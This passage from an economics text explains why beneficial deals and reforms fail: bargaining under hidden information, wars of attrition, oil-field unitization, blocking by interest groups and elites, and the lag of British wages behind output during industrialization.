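No bargaining procedure can reliably prevent this, as Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved for a buyer and a seller of a single object. The object is worth v to the buyer, and giving it up costs the seller c. Each knows their own number but only the range and the odds of the other's. If the two ranges overlap and every number in them is possible, no procedure can meet all these conditions when both people act in their own interest:

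- The object changes hands whenever v is greater than c, and only then.
- Both take part voluntarily, so neither expects to lose by it.
- No outsider puts in money.

The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids, mediation and any other set of rules. In each case, a mediator could ask the buyer for her value and the seller for his cost in confidence, then play each one's best strategy for them. Neither would have a reason to lie, and the result would be the same, so the proof only has to deal with procedures in which people report honestly. To keep reports honest, a buyer with a high value must keep enough profit that she doesn't prefer to claim a low one, and a seller with a low cost must keep enough that he doesn't prefer to claim a high one, but the trade doesn't produce enough to give both of them that much.

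In the standard case, the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade happened, the gain would average 1/6, counting pairs with nothing to gain from trading as zero. Making all those trades happen would require an outsider to contribute an average of 1/6, which is as much as the trades are worth.

Without a subsidy, the highest possible average gain is 9/64. The buyer and seller can achieve this by each writing down a price and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In the best equilibrium, the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, so they trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4.

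Suppose the object is worth 0.6 to the buyer and costs the seller 0.4. The buyer offers 0.48, the seller asks for 0.52, and the sale fails, although a price of 0.5 would have given each of them 0.1. The buyer's low offer was still reasonable, because she doesn't know the seller's cost. An offer of 0.6 would succeed 53% of the time, with an average profit of about 0.09 when it did. An offer of 0.48 succeeds only 35% of the time, but her average profit when it does is 0.175, so her expected profit is higher.

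The average gain of 9/64 is the integral of g(1 − g) from 1/4 to 1, where g is the gap between value and cost and 1 − g is its probability density. This range covers the trades that still happen. Starting the integral at 0 includes every worthwhile trade and gives 1/6. The pair misses 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the total gain, because the trades that fail are those with the smallest gains. Other equilibria and other procedures can do worse.

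The result depends on doubt about whether trade would benefit both sides. If everyone knew that the buyer's value was at least 0.6 and the seller's cost at most 0.4, both would always gain from trading at a fixed price of 0.5. Competition also helps. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites several proofs that trade becomes almost fully efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

Texas provides a rough test of the value of competition. Early in the twentieth century, its legislature assigned thousands of neighboring parcels to different systems for leasing oil and gas rights. According to *Relinquishing Riches*, leases auctioned during the later fracking boom brought in at least 55% more up front than informally negotiated ones, and produced 40% more. Hidden information probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because an auction may also find a more capable driller.

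### Waiting for the other side to give in

A fixed price solves the problem only if somebody can impose it. Even when two sides know that a deal would benefit both, each can hold out for its own terms. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) use this to explain why governments let high inflation continue long after everyone agrees it has to end. They borrow a model from biology, the "war of attrition", in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up.

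In the model, a government covers its deficit by borrowing abroad and printing money. Ending the inflation, which economists call stabilization, requires higher taxes. Either of two groups can block any plan, and the group that gives in pays more than half of the new taxes.

Suppose the taxes total 100, and the group that gives in pays 70 while the other pays 30. Winning therefore saves a group 40. A group that loses 2 a month from inflation gains by waiting another month if it thinks the other is more than 5% likely to give in that month. A group that loses 4 a month needs a chance above 10%. Neither knows how much the other is losing, so at first each can hope that its opponent is desperate. That becomes less likely with every month that passes, and the group that suffers more gives in first.

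If one group loses 2 a month and the other 1.5, and the first gives in after ten months, their total costs are 90 and 45. If the first group had given in on day one, they would have paid 70 and 30. Both would have been better off, but waiting was a reasonable gamble for each.

The delay happens only if the split is unequal and the groups don't know each other's losses. With a 50–50 split, neither group would gain by waiting. If the groups knew each other's losses, the weaker one would know it was going to lose and would give in immediately to avoid the months of inflation.

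A more unequal split makes the wait longer. If the loser had to pay 90 and the winner 10, winning would save 80, so a 2.5% chance of winning would justify waiting another month at a cost of 2. Wages that rise automatically with prices also prolong the wait, because they make inflation easier to live with. A crisis can shorten the wait, sometimes by enough to leave the country better off overall.

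In the model, the people whom inflation hurts most give in first and then pay most of the taxes. They may well be the poor, who own fewer assets that hold their value when prices rise.

Alesina and Drazen point to Europe after the First World War. In France and Italy, politicians agreed that the deficits had to shrink but fought over whom to tax. Both countries stabilized after the right consolidated power, and the working class bore a disproportionate share of the burden. The plan that worked for the French prime minister Raymond Poincaré in 1926 was much like the one that had failed in 1924. In Britain, where the Conservatives were already dominant, stabilization came quickly. These cases helped inspire the model, so they can't also be used to test it.

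### Crises and strong governments

Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) tested several of the model's predictions in *Who Adjusts and When?*, using a large sample of rich and developing countries between 1960 and 2003. They counted a country as in crisis if its deficit was above 4.75% of GDP or its inflation was above about 14%, the cutoffs for the worst quarter of the sample.

| Change after a crisis, in percentage points | Directly elected president | Other systems |
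|---|---|---|
| **Deficit as a share of GDP, after one year** | −3.4 | −1.5 |
| **Deficit as a share of GDP, after four years** | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| **Inflation, after one year** | −11.6 | −3.7 |
| **Inflation, after four years** | −24.7 | −11.0 |

Governments whose party controlled the legislature also cut deficits faster, and stabilizations were more likely just after an election. International Monetary Fund programs had a weak effect at best. Alesina and colleagues warn that cause and effect are hard to separate in these findings. An unusually large deficit often shrinks anyway, so the differences between governments are more informative than the improvements themselves.

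Those differences suggest that conflict over who pays does delay stabilization. They are weaker evidence that hidden losses cause the delay, since a strong government can override its opponents whether or not anyone knows how long they could hold out. The model's more distinctive prediction is that stabilization becomes more likely over time, even if nothing else changes. In 2002, Hamann and Prati looked for this effect in countries with inflation above 40% a year and did not find it. Their explanation, which Alesina and colleagues accept, is that countries learn to live with inflation by tying wages and contracts to prices. That may be right, but this part of the theory still has little direct support.

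### One oil field, many owners

American oil fields provide a better count of how often people fail to agree on a deal with large gains. Oil moves underground, and under American law it belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. If several companies hold leases on one field, each has a reason to drill before its neighbors drain the oil. They drill too many wells, the pressure falls, and much of the oil stays trapped.

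The owners can avoid this through "unitization", in which one company runs the whole field and all the owners share the net revenue. In the 1940s, the trade magazine *Oil Weekly* estimated that early unitization could recover two to five times as much oil from some types of field as unrestrained drilling. Yet in 1947, owners had fully unitized only 12 of more than 3,000 active American fields and partly unitized 285, according to a count by the economist Joe Bain, cited by Libecap (2018) in *Douglass C. North*.

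Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, tracked three states over the next three decades. The table shows the percentage of each state's oil that came from fully unitized fields.

| Year | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 58 | 9 | 0 |
| 1960 | 64 | 24 | 7 |
| 1975 | 82 | 38 | 20 |

Owners disagreed mainly about what each lease was worth. They had to fix their shares permanently at the start, because joint management changes how oil flows through the field and nobody can tell afterwards which lease the oil came from. Each company knew its own part of the field best, and engineers could interpret the same rock very differently. At the Prentice field in west Texas, their estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60–100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years.

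Suppose a field would yield $100 million if the owners drilled separately and $150 million if they unitized it. One company expects $15 million from drilling its own lease, but the others' engineers put the lease at 9% of the field. That share of the joint operation would bring the company only $13.5 million, so it refuses. The others could offer 11%, or $16.5 million, but a company whose lease would yield only $9 million could also claim to expect $15 million, and they can't reliably tell the two apart.

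Small companies with one good lease were the most likely to hold out. A large company with leases across the field could accept a low estimate for one because it would gain on the rest. Small companies in Texas and Oklahoma also had reason to refuse because state rules let them drill more wells per acre than large companies could.

Agreement became easier as a field ran dry and the estimates converged, but by then the owners had lost much of the potential gain. In seven large Texas fields, negotiations took four to nine years and still left some owners out. The owners of the Slaughter field ended up running 28 separate operations. They spent more than $150 million drilling 427 wells to keep oil from crossing the boundaries between these operations. A single operation would not have needed those wells.

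Some of these failures may not have been missed opportunities. *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Smith, 2001) shows that a field containing both oil and gas may have no joint management plan that leaves every owner better off. The count also leaves out partial agreements. *Unitization of Oil and Gas Fields in Texas* (Weaver, 1986) describes how Texas achieved substantial unitization without a law requiring it. In 1971, the state's 15 largest partial units alone produced 26% of its oil.

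### Agreeing early, or outvoting the holdouts

Wyoming did so well because most of its oil was on federal land, where the government encouraged companies to unitize before they drilled. Nobody knew yet where the oil was, so the companies could share revenue by acreage. As in Ginzburg's model of a committee, they agreed more easily while they were unsure who would gain.

The federal government also extended the leases of companies that unitized and exempted them from limits on how much land they could hold. But it offered the same rewards on older federal fields, where companies had drilled before negotiating, and the talks there dragged on and often collapsed. This is good evidence that timing mattered. However, federal leases were also larger than private ones, so fewer companies had to agree, which may explain some of Wyoming's lead.

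Oklahoma let companies holding most of a field's acreage force the rest to unitize. Its 1945 law required the consent of companies holding 85% of the acreage, and in 1951 the legislature lowered the threshold to 63%. Texas required everyone to agree. In a random sample of 261 unitized fields in Oklahoma, 51% had been unitized without unanimous consent, so the power to compel holdouts mattered.

Libecap and Wiggins estimate that in 1975, after allowing for field size and age, Oklahoma's rules added 14 percentage points to its unitized share compared with Texas, and federal rules added 59 points in Wyoming. Their estimate for Oklahoma over the whole period is 37 points, which is hard to believe because it exceeds the state's average share of about 26%.

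West Cement Medrano was one of the first fields where Oklahoma used its law to require joint management, which had raised output there by 70,000 barrels a day by 1951. Opponents had tried to repeal the law in 1947. A company that loses from its assigned share has little reason to care that the field as a whole produces more. Compulsion can therefore increase total output without making every owner better off.

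### Forty votes to three

Superfund, the American system for cleaning up toxic waste sites, was wasting a lot of money on legal disputes when the Clinton administration tried to reform it. Stiglitz cites a study that found insurers had spent 12% of their Superfund outlays on cleanup and 80% on legal fees. The administration worked out a plan with environmentalists, insurers and the businesses that had to pay. Lawyers were almost the only people who would have lost from the plan, and a House committee approved it by 40 votes to 3.

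The bill died before the congressional elections of November 1994. According to Stiglitz, the Republican leader in the Senate, Bob Dole, used his power over the agenda to kill it because he did not want to give Clinton a victory. Sharing the credit would not have solved this, because Clinton had claimed he could break the deadlock in Congress, and even a bipartisan success would have supported that claim.

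The Republicans then won control of Congress, and businesses that had backed the compromise decided they could get a better one, but the stalemate continued. In a war of attrition, it makes sense to hold out just before an election, which may show who is stronger. Here the election encouraged one side to start bargaining again. Stiglitz suggests that businesses may have wanted to show their resolve, or hoped for still better terms after the 1996 election. He also mentions that lobbyists had little reason to want a quick settlement, and that some participants may have misjudged the situation.

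Stiglitz is inferring Dole's motives, and Dole may also have objected to the bill itself. But the incentive Stiglitz describes is real, because a reform can benefit everyone it directly affects and still harm a politician who can block it.

Rivals can cooperate when they share an opponent. Before the 1996 election, Clinton and the Republican Congress passed a flurry of laws together, which many observers saw as a joint effort by incumbents to stay in office.

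## When powerful groups block a change or shape it for themselves

Bob Dole could stop the Superfund bill because his office gave him power over the Senate's agenda. Most interest groups have to organize to get that kind of influence. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why organizing is easier for small groups with a lot at stake.

### One billion dollars against two billion

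Suppose ending a tariff would cost 1,000 firms $1 million a year each and save 100 million consumers $20 a year each. Consumers would gain $2 billion a year and the firms would lose $1 billion. An annual tax of $15 per consumer could fund a yearly payment of $1.5 million to each firm, which would leave everyone better off.

If a lobbying campaign to keep the tariff costs $50 million, each firm has to contribute $50,000, or 5% of what it would lose in a single year without the tariff. Consumers could match the campaign's budget with 50 cents each, but finding and persuading them would cost far more than 50 cents a person. A consumer who contributes nothing also gets the same $20 if the others get the tariff removed.

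Firms face this temptation too, since any one of them could leave the campaign to the other 999. But they probably already have a trade association, which can offer members benefits that outsiders don't get, such as market data or legal advice. Olson called these "selective incentives".

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Mancur Olson applied the argument to whole economies. Lobbies take decades to organize, so he expected countries with long political stability to accumulate them and become slower at adopting new technology. He thought this helped explain why Britain grew slowly after 1945 while West Germany and Japan, where dictatorship and defeat had broken up many lobbies, grew quickly. But both countries were also rebuilding after the war and copying American methods, so they would probably have grown quickly anyway.

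### Losing income and losing power

In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) doubt that the fear of losing income explains much of the resistance to new technology. People who stood to lose income have rarely stopped a major economic change, and even the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England, failed. A group strong enough to block a technology should also be strong enough to let it in and tax the gains. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that the groups with a reason to block are "political losers", who have power now and expect the change to take it away. Because of the commitment problem, nobody can credibly promise to compensate them.

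In an example with the structure of their model, a ruler collects 300 in taxes from the citizens and owns the country's only cloth mill, which earns 100. A rival has a better machine. If the ruler lets the rival in, the mill earns nothing, but the ruler can tax the rival 150 if still in power. Keeping the rival out costs 20, preserves the mill's profit and gives the ruler a 90% chance of staying in power.

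| Chance of staying in power if the rival enters | Expected value of letting the rival in | Expected value of keeping the rival out | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 405 | 350 | Lets the rival in |
| 60% | 270 | 350 | Keeps the rival out |

The mill loses its 100 in both cases, so only the threat to the ruler's power changes the decision. If there were no taxes from citizens to lose, even a ruler with a 60% chance of staying in power would let the rival in, because the expected payoff would be 90 instead of 80.

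The argument is less convincing for groups with narrower influence. American dairy farmers can defend the rules that raise the price of milk, but they can't tax the rest of the country, so they have good reason to block a reform that threatens only their income. Acemoglu and Robinson allow for limits of this kind but consider them less important.

### Rulers who are neither safe nor desperate

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) presents a later model in which citizens can replace the ruler. A new technology causes upheaval, which reduces the ruler's advantage over challengers. But a ruler who blocks it gives citizens a reason to prefer someone who would adopt it.

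Suppose the technology raises output by 10% and halves the ruler's advantage. A ruler who has no advantage and adopts it has a 50% chance of staying in power. Blocking it preserves the full advantage but reduces the ruler's support by 10 percentage points. The ruler takes a fixed share of output, so the last two columns show output (100 today) multiplied by the ruler's chance of staying in power.

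| Ruler's advantage, in percentage points | Chance of staying after adopting | Chance of staying after blocking | Value of adopting | Value of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 55 | 40 |
| 60 | 80% | 100% | 88 | 100 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 110 | 100 |

Rulers with no advantage adopt the technology to survive, and rulers with an overwhelming advantage can adopt it safely, but those with a moderate advantage block it.

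The model also predicts more blocking when holding power is very lucrative. Foreign threats make blocking less likely, because a backward country is easier to invade.

### Railways and the fear of revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson use these ideas to explain why Russia and the Habsburg empire, which ruled Austria, Hungary and much of central Europe, industrialized later than Britain and Germany. The railway figures below are from their 2000 paper. The industry figures are from their 2006 paper and measure industrial output per person, with the United Kingdom in 1900 set at 100.

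| | Railways in 1850, km | Industry, 1800 | Industry, 1860 | Industry, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 9,797 | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| Germany | 5,856 | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Habsburg empire | 1,357 | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | 501 | 6 | 8 | 20 |

Some rulers feared the political effects of industry. The Habsburg emperor Francis I refused a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", according to a historian whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote. Officials in Vienna worried that factories would create a revolutionary working class. The Russian government had similar fears about gathering workers in cities and giving them a way to travel.

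Landowners in both empires also had a lot to lose, because many still depended on peasants' forced labor. In Britain, by contrast, the House of Lords protected landowners' interests until the early twentieth century, even as Parliament extended the vote. German landowners allied with industrialists and obtained tariffs on imported grain after the 1870s.

British landowners may have tolerated industry because it was making them richer. Acemoglu and Robinson note that land rents rose in real terms during the first half of the nineteenth century. If rising income explains their tolerance, Britain can't show whether landowners would have accepted a loss of income as long as they kept their power.

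The timing of Germany's railway building also fits the theory poorly. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the landowners' position became secure only after 1850, and before then the Prussian authorities were suspicious of railways. Yet by 1850 Germany already had more than four times as much track as the Habsburg empire. Germany was still divided into dozens of states, so a ruler who refused a railway risked seeing a neighbor build one. This competition may have mattered more than the landowners' security.

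The two empires were also less hostile to railways than the theory suggests. Tsar Nicholas I ordered a line of about 650 km between St Petersburg and Moscow over his finance minister's objections, and it opened in 1851, just too late to be counted in the table. The Habsburg government began building main lines itself in the 1840s. Russia also had other obstacles, and *Russian Railways and Economic Development* (Munro 2013) emphasizes serfdom, primitive farming and the vast distances between natural resources. In the same industrial estimates, Italy reached only 26 by 1913 and Spain 22, both below the Habsburg empire.

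Russia's reversal after losing the Crimean War in 1856 is better evidence. Distances were as great as before, but the new tsar, Alexander II, started a large railway program and freed the serfs. The 1905 revolution later showed that the old fears about industrial workers had been reasonable. But the defeat may have taught the government how useful railways were, and Alexander might have acted differently from Nicholas even without the defeat.

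Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of this history speculative. Tucker (2013) complains in *Leave it to losers* that Acemoglu's models seem to "point in every direction at once". This is a fair worry about a theory in which both strong and weak rulers innovate. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure how secure a ruler was without using the ruler's later decisions about railways as evidence.

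Landowners could also have opposed factories for the simpler reason that factories compete with them for workers. Acemoglu's *Modeling Inefficient Institutions* includes this motive in a more general model, where an elite may hold back other producers to keep labor cheap, to extract revenue from them or to weaken them as political rivals. Fear of losing either income or power would often have led a Russian noble to oppose factories.

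### When a majority has the wrong skills

Ordinary voters can block a technology too. *Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992) models an economy in which people live for three periods and can become managers in the third if they spend the first two learning one technology. Managers earn more when many young people work for them. A new technology draws some of the young away, so people who have invested in an old technology want a tax high enough to keep the new one out. The young want the new technology, and so do older people without special skills, because it leaves them fewer young workers to compete with.

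If each of the three age groups has 100 voters, and 160 of the 200 older voters have skills in an old technology, they can ban the new one by 160 votes to 140. If only 120 do, the ban fails by 180 votes to 120. After a ban, the young have only old technologies to learn, so many of them will have a reason to support a ban when they are older. Even if two countries have the same opportunities, one can therefore grow permanently while the other stagnates permanently, because their people started with different skills.

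The published version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996), finds long cycles instead. In its model, people who introduced one technology get the next one banned, and innovation resumes only as they leave the economy. The gains do arrive, but people who spend their working lives in the stagnant part of the cycle miss them.

The models leave out compensation. In the 1992 version, Krusell and Rios-Rull concede that if governments could make suitable payments, a party could win by offering the new technology together with compensation. They think it realistic to exclude this because governments have trouble committing to such payments. Their main real example is typesetters, who delayed computerized typesetting in many industrialized countries but did not save their trade.

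### The dispute over guilds

Craft guilds, which controlled many trades in European towns for more than five centuries, had both special skills and political influence. In *The Economics of Guilds* (2014), the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argues that they lasted because they benefited two powerful groups, their members and rulers. Rulers gave guild members the exclusive right to practice a trade, and members shared the resulting profits with them through taxes, loans and fees. Both groups gained more than they would have under open competition, but customers paid higher prices and many people, including most women, could not enter the trade.

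S. R. Epstein had taken the opposite view in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998). He argued that guilds survived because they made it worthwhile for masters to train apprentices, and that skilled workers spread new techniques as they traveled between towns. He also argued that guilds let inventors profit from their ideas for a while. In his account, guilds disappeared because governments abolished them, not because they had failed economically.

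Guilds' long survival fits both accounts. On training, Ogilvie replies that apprenticeship also worked in places and trades without strong guilds. Broad comparisons between countries don't settle the matter. England was the first country to industrialize, and did so after its guilds had lost much of their power, but guilds multiplied in the Dutch Republic during its most prosperous century.

Individual inventions are more informative. The ribbon loom let one worker weave a dozen or more ribbons at once. Ribbon makers fought it across Europe, and in 1685 the Holy Roman Emperor banned it. London weavers rioted against similar looms in 1675 but could not stop them. A guild could be good at teaching a craft and still oppose a machine that made the craft worthless. Ogilvie seems to have the stronger case on labor-saving machines, although bans like the emperor's mostly delayed the loom rather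 than stopping it.

### Winners who stopped halfway

So far, the people blocking change have been those who expected to lose from it. In *Winners Take All*, Hellman (1998) found that after communism collapsed in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, the most serious obstacles to reform came from people who had already gained from it. Many economists had expected angry voters to reverse the reforms, which would cause unemployment and higher prices before they brought any benefits.

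If a government allows free oil exports but still controls domestic prices, the manager of a state oil company could, for example, buy oil at $3 a barrel, sell it abroad for $15 and keep the $12 difference. Freeing domestic prices would eliminate that profit, so the manager supports free exports but fights price reform. Hellman describes bankers, local officials and new owners of privatized companies who had similar reasons to stop reform halfway.

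He compared four groups of countries, leaving out those at war. The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of income inequality.

| Extent of reform | Rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 | Fall in GDP, 1989 to 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 18% | 19% |
| High intermediate | 43% | 35% |
| Low intermediate | 53% | 43% |
| Slow | 30% | 28% |

The countries in the middle had the largest rise in inequality and the deepest slump. In Russia, the richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points.

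Voters removed reform governments in six of the advanced and high-intermediate countries, but the reforms were rarely reversed. Between 1989 and 1994, the World Bank recorded only two declines in its reform scores among all the postcommunist countries, both from 0.9 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1. Countries with stronger political rights also reformed more, with a correlation of 0.78. Hellman attributes this to elections, which gave the people harmed by partial reform some power over those who were profiting from it.

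He does not claim that these comparisons prove cause and effect. UCLA's *The variable fates of former Soviet nations* points to geography, since most former Soviet satellites came to resemble the countries just beyond the old bloc's border. Being close to Western Europe could have encouraged both democracy and reform.

Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, tested the argument on 25 countries with data up to 1999. He agreed that losers had not endangered reform. He estimated that output per person would be a little under 24% below its 1987 level in a typical democracy and about 32% below in an otherwise similar authoritarian country. But inflation was lower and growth was better under longer-serving leaders, mainly outside democracies. Hellman's model suggests the opposite, because a secure leader should be better able to protect the early winners. Slantchev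 also found no systematic way to measure the winners' influence, so he could not test the central claim.

Frye's *Perils of Polarization* (2002) offers a different explanation for halfway reform. Where former communists and their opponents were both strong, neither side could impose its program, and the result was a war of attrition like the one Alesina and Drazen describe. Frye later found, in *Building States and Markets After Communism*, that democracy was associated with more reform when political polarization was low, and that this association was weaker when polarization was high.

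Whatever the cause, the early differences lasted. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, countries that reformed early and quickly were still well ahead after 25 years. UCLA reports that reform became very slow almost everywhere from the mid-1990s, and that the countries' ranking changed little afterwards. Early winners could have caused the slowdown, but it may also have happened because governments finished the easy reforms first.

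### Becker's defense of pressure groups

The economist Gary Becker was more optimistic about lobbying. In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), he argued that the more wasteful a policy is, the harder its opponents push and the less hard its supporters push. In the tariff example, consumers lose $2 for every dollar the firms receive. If the tariff became more wasteful, consumers would lose more for each dollar the firms gained, so consumers would have more reason to fight it and the firms would have less to gain by defending it.

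Becker's argument also suggests that groups will look for cheaper ways to get what they want. If the government could give the firms $1 billion directly at a total cost to the public of $1.2 billion, the firms would be just as well off as under the tariff and each consumer would save $8. Both sides should prefer the direct payment. But American dairy farmers seem to have preferred the more wasteful method. Stiglitz argues that this is because a visible payment would be easier to cut.

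If Becker is right, governments should give less protection where protection wastes more, whereas waste should matter little if only organization counts. *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities* (2008) explores farm policy as a way to test such claims, because the same support wastes more money when farmers and shoppers respond strongly to prices. In 1987, the agricultural economist Bruce Gardner compared 17 American farm products and found some support for both views. Producers tended to get more help when it was less wasteful, and also when they were easier to organize.

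The deregulation of American trucking in 1980 is consistent with Olson's view as well as Becker's. Congress opened the industry to competition even though trucking companies and the Teamsters union were well organized and had a lot to lose, which seems to favor Becker. But large manufacturers and retailers, who paid the freight bills, had lobbied for the change, and they were also a fairly small group with a lot at stake, as Olson would have expected.

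Becker's mechanism also works only if the people harmed by a policy can oppose it. Russian serfs could not lobby against the policies that kept their country poor, however wasteful those policies became. Hellman found that countries with stronger political rights reformed further, which is consistent with Becker's argument but also shows how much that argument depends on who is allowed to take part in politics.

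## Britain's industrialization: output rose decades before wages did

Britain's landowners let industry grow, while rulers in Russia and the Habsburg empire held it back. British workers eventually shared in the gains, but historians disagree about how long this took. Many of the people whom the first machines replaced benefited too late or not at all.

### Engels' pause

In his 1845 account of working-class life in England, Friedrich Engels wrote that industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after him because his description fits the figures for output and real wages (wages adjusted for the prices workers pay) fairly well.

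| | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| **1780–1840** | +46% | +12% |
| **1840–1900** | +90% | +123% |

Between 1780 and 1900, real wages in Britain rose about 2.5-fold and output per worker about 2.8-fold. Someone who predicted in 1780 that industry would make British workers richer would have been right by 1900, but a person who started work in 1780 could have retired after 40 or 50 years without seeing much of the improvement.

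Allen calculates that profits grew from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% by the mid-nineteenth. Labor's share fell from about 60% to about 50%, then recovered by 1900. He has no direct count of profits, so he subtracts wages and land rents from total output and treats the rest as profit. Any error in the wage figures becomes an error in the profit figures.

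### Why profits might rise first

In Allen's explanation, inventions such as mechanical spinning and the steam engine became important enough to affect the whole economy only after 1800. They let each worker produce more, but only with more capital. Employers needed machines and buildings, and the people who moved to the new industrial towns needed houses and streets. Most firms could not make up for a shortage of capital by hiring more people. Capital was therefore scarce, and the yearly return on it rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

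Workers saved almost nothing, while capitalists saved about 20% of their profits and landowners about 14% of their rents. Investment grew with profits, from about 6% of national output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By the mid-nineteenth century, the country had built enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and wages began to rise along with output.

To illustrate the two stages, suppose an invention lets each worker do the work of one and a half, provided there is enough capital. The number of workers stays the same.

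| | Before the invention | After it, with the same capital | After capital has grown by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| **Wages** | 60 | 62.5 | 90 |
| **Profits** | 40 | 62.5 | 60 |

In an example where technology suddenly improves, output at first rises by 25% but wages by only 4%, because owners of scarce capital take almost all the gain. Once the extra capital exists, wages are 50% higher than at the start. The example assumes that firms could substitute capital and workers for each other more easily than Allen estimates. With his estimate, the same sudden improvement would cut wages by more than half. In Britain, technology and capital both grew gradually, and wages stayed flat.

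Population growth made the shortage worse, since every additional worker needed equipment and a home. When Allen removed population growth from his model, the pause almost disappeared. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages kept up with output, so its growth alone cannot explain the pause.

Allen set up the model to match the division of income in 1770 and 1860. It also gave roughly the right date for the turning point, which he had not built in. He concludes that wages could not have kept pace with output, because income had to shift toward people who would invest it. That conclusion seems too strong, because on his own figures capitalists saved only about a fifth of their profits. A tax on what they spent could have helped displaced workers without reducing investment much.

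### How long the pause lasted

The gap between wages and output depends heavily on which wage estimates one uses. The next table lists four. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) compares three of them with Charles Feinstein's 12%.

| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's money wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
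| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts also finds that output per worker rose by about 39%, and that Allen's figure of 46% is a miscalculation. If Gregory Clark's wage estimate is right, wages grew faster than output per worker. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's estimate, based on men hired by the year, implies that wages roughly kept pace with output per worker.

Clark and Feinstein largely agree on how much money workers earned but disagree on prices, mainly after 1815. Clark's original index gave bread and flour only 18.5% of a worker's budget, compared with about 30% in Feinstein's. Clark had relied partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, and he later raised the figure to about Feinstein's level. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, prefer Allen's index, which combines parts of both and is closer to Feinstein's. Crafts also sees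 no good reason to prefer the more optimistic wage data.

However, Crafts rejects Allen's claim that profits grew at workers' expense. He calculates labor's share of national income by comparing wages with the prices of what Britain produced, which fell relative to the prices of what workers bought. If a mill worker produces 25% more cloth and the price of cloth falls by 20%, the mill's revenue is unchanged, so her wage can stay the same without increasing the owner's share. At the same wage and the same bread price, she can't buy more bread than before. The gain goes to the people who buy the cloth, and many buyers of British cloth lived abroad. By 1814–16, cotton goods made up 42% of British exports.

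On this basis, labor's share was 56% in 1800 and 59% in 1840. Profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, while landowners' share fell from 22% to 8.5%. Crafts describes this as a transfer from old wealth to new.

He also thinks workers did well considering how fast the population was growing. Using estimates of how population growth had affected wages in earlier centuries, he calculates that wages would have been about 25% lower by 1820 without the new economy's growth. Instead, they rose by about 12% between 1770 and 1820. A worker in 1820 was hardly better off than her grandparents, but may have been much better off than she would have been in a Britain without industry. The second claim is less certain, because industrial jobs may themselves have encouraged people to marry earlier and have more children.

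Some findings hold whichever estimates are used. Average real wages barely rose before about 1815, even in Clark's series, and almost everyone agrees that they grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s. Profits rose as a share of income, though it is unclear whether workers' or landowners' share fell as a result. There is therefore good evidence that wage growth stalled for several decades, but not that capitalists took nearly all the gains.

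Wages also don't measure living conditions in the new towns or working conditions in the factories. Acemoglu and Johnson cite parts of Manchester where 7,095 people shared 33 toilets. They also draw on the historian E. P. Thompson, who emphasized that factory workers lost control over when and how they worked.

### The women who spun by hand

The first large group to lose their work were hand spinners, almost all of them women and children, who spun wool, cotton and flax at home. One weaver could use the yarn of up to ten spinners, according to the economic historian Joyce Burnette. Around 1770, hand spinning employed about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, according to Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. Most spinners fitted the work around housework and farm work, and many depended on it in winter.

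In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours. By about 1795, it took 300 hours with the latest machines. In 1851, less than 1% of the population worked in the factory jobs these machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

*Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) explains why few hand spinners could move to the factory jobs. Factories probably paid about twice as much as hand spinning in the 1790s. But spinners lived all over the country, while the mills clustered beside northern rivers and later in northern towns. A farm laborer's wife in East Anglia could not take a job in Lancashire unless her husband found one too, and the early mills had few jobs for men. Many mill owners employed workhouse orphans, who had no families to house.

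Britain kept no unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider used other records, including replies from 1,563 parishes to a government survey on poverty in 1834. Of these, 34% reported little or irregular work for women, and 14% reported none. He also compared places that answered the survey with what the writer Arthur Young had recorded about them around 1770. More than 40% of these places had reported spinning in Young's time. In the 1830s none did, and half had only little or irregular work for women.

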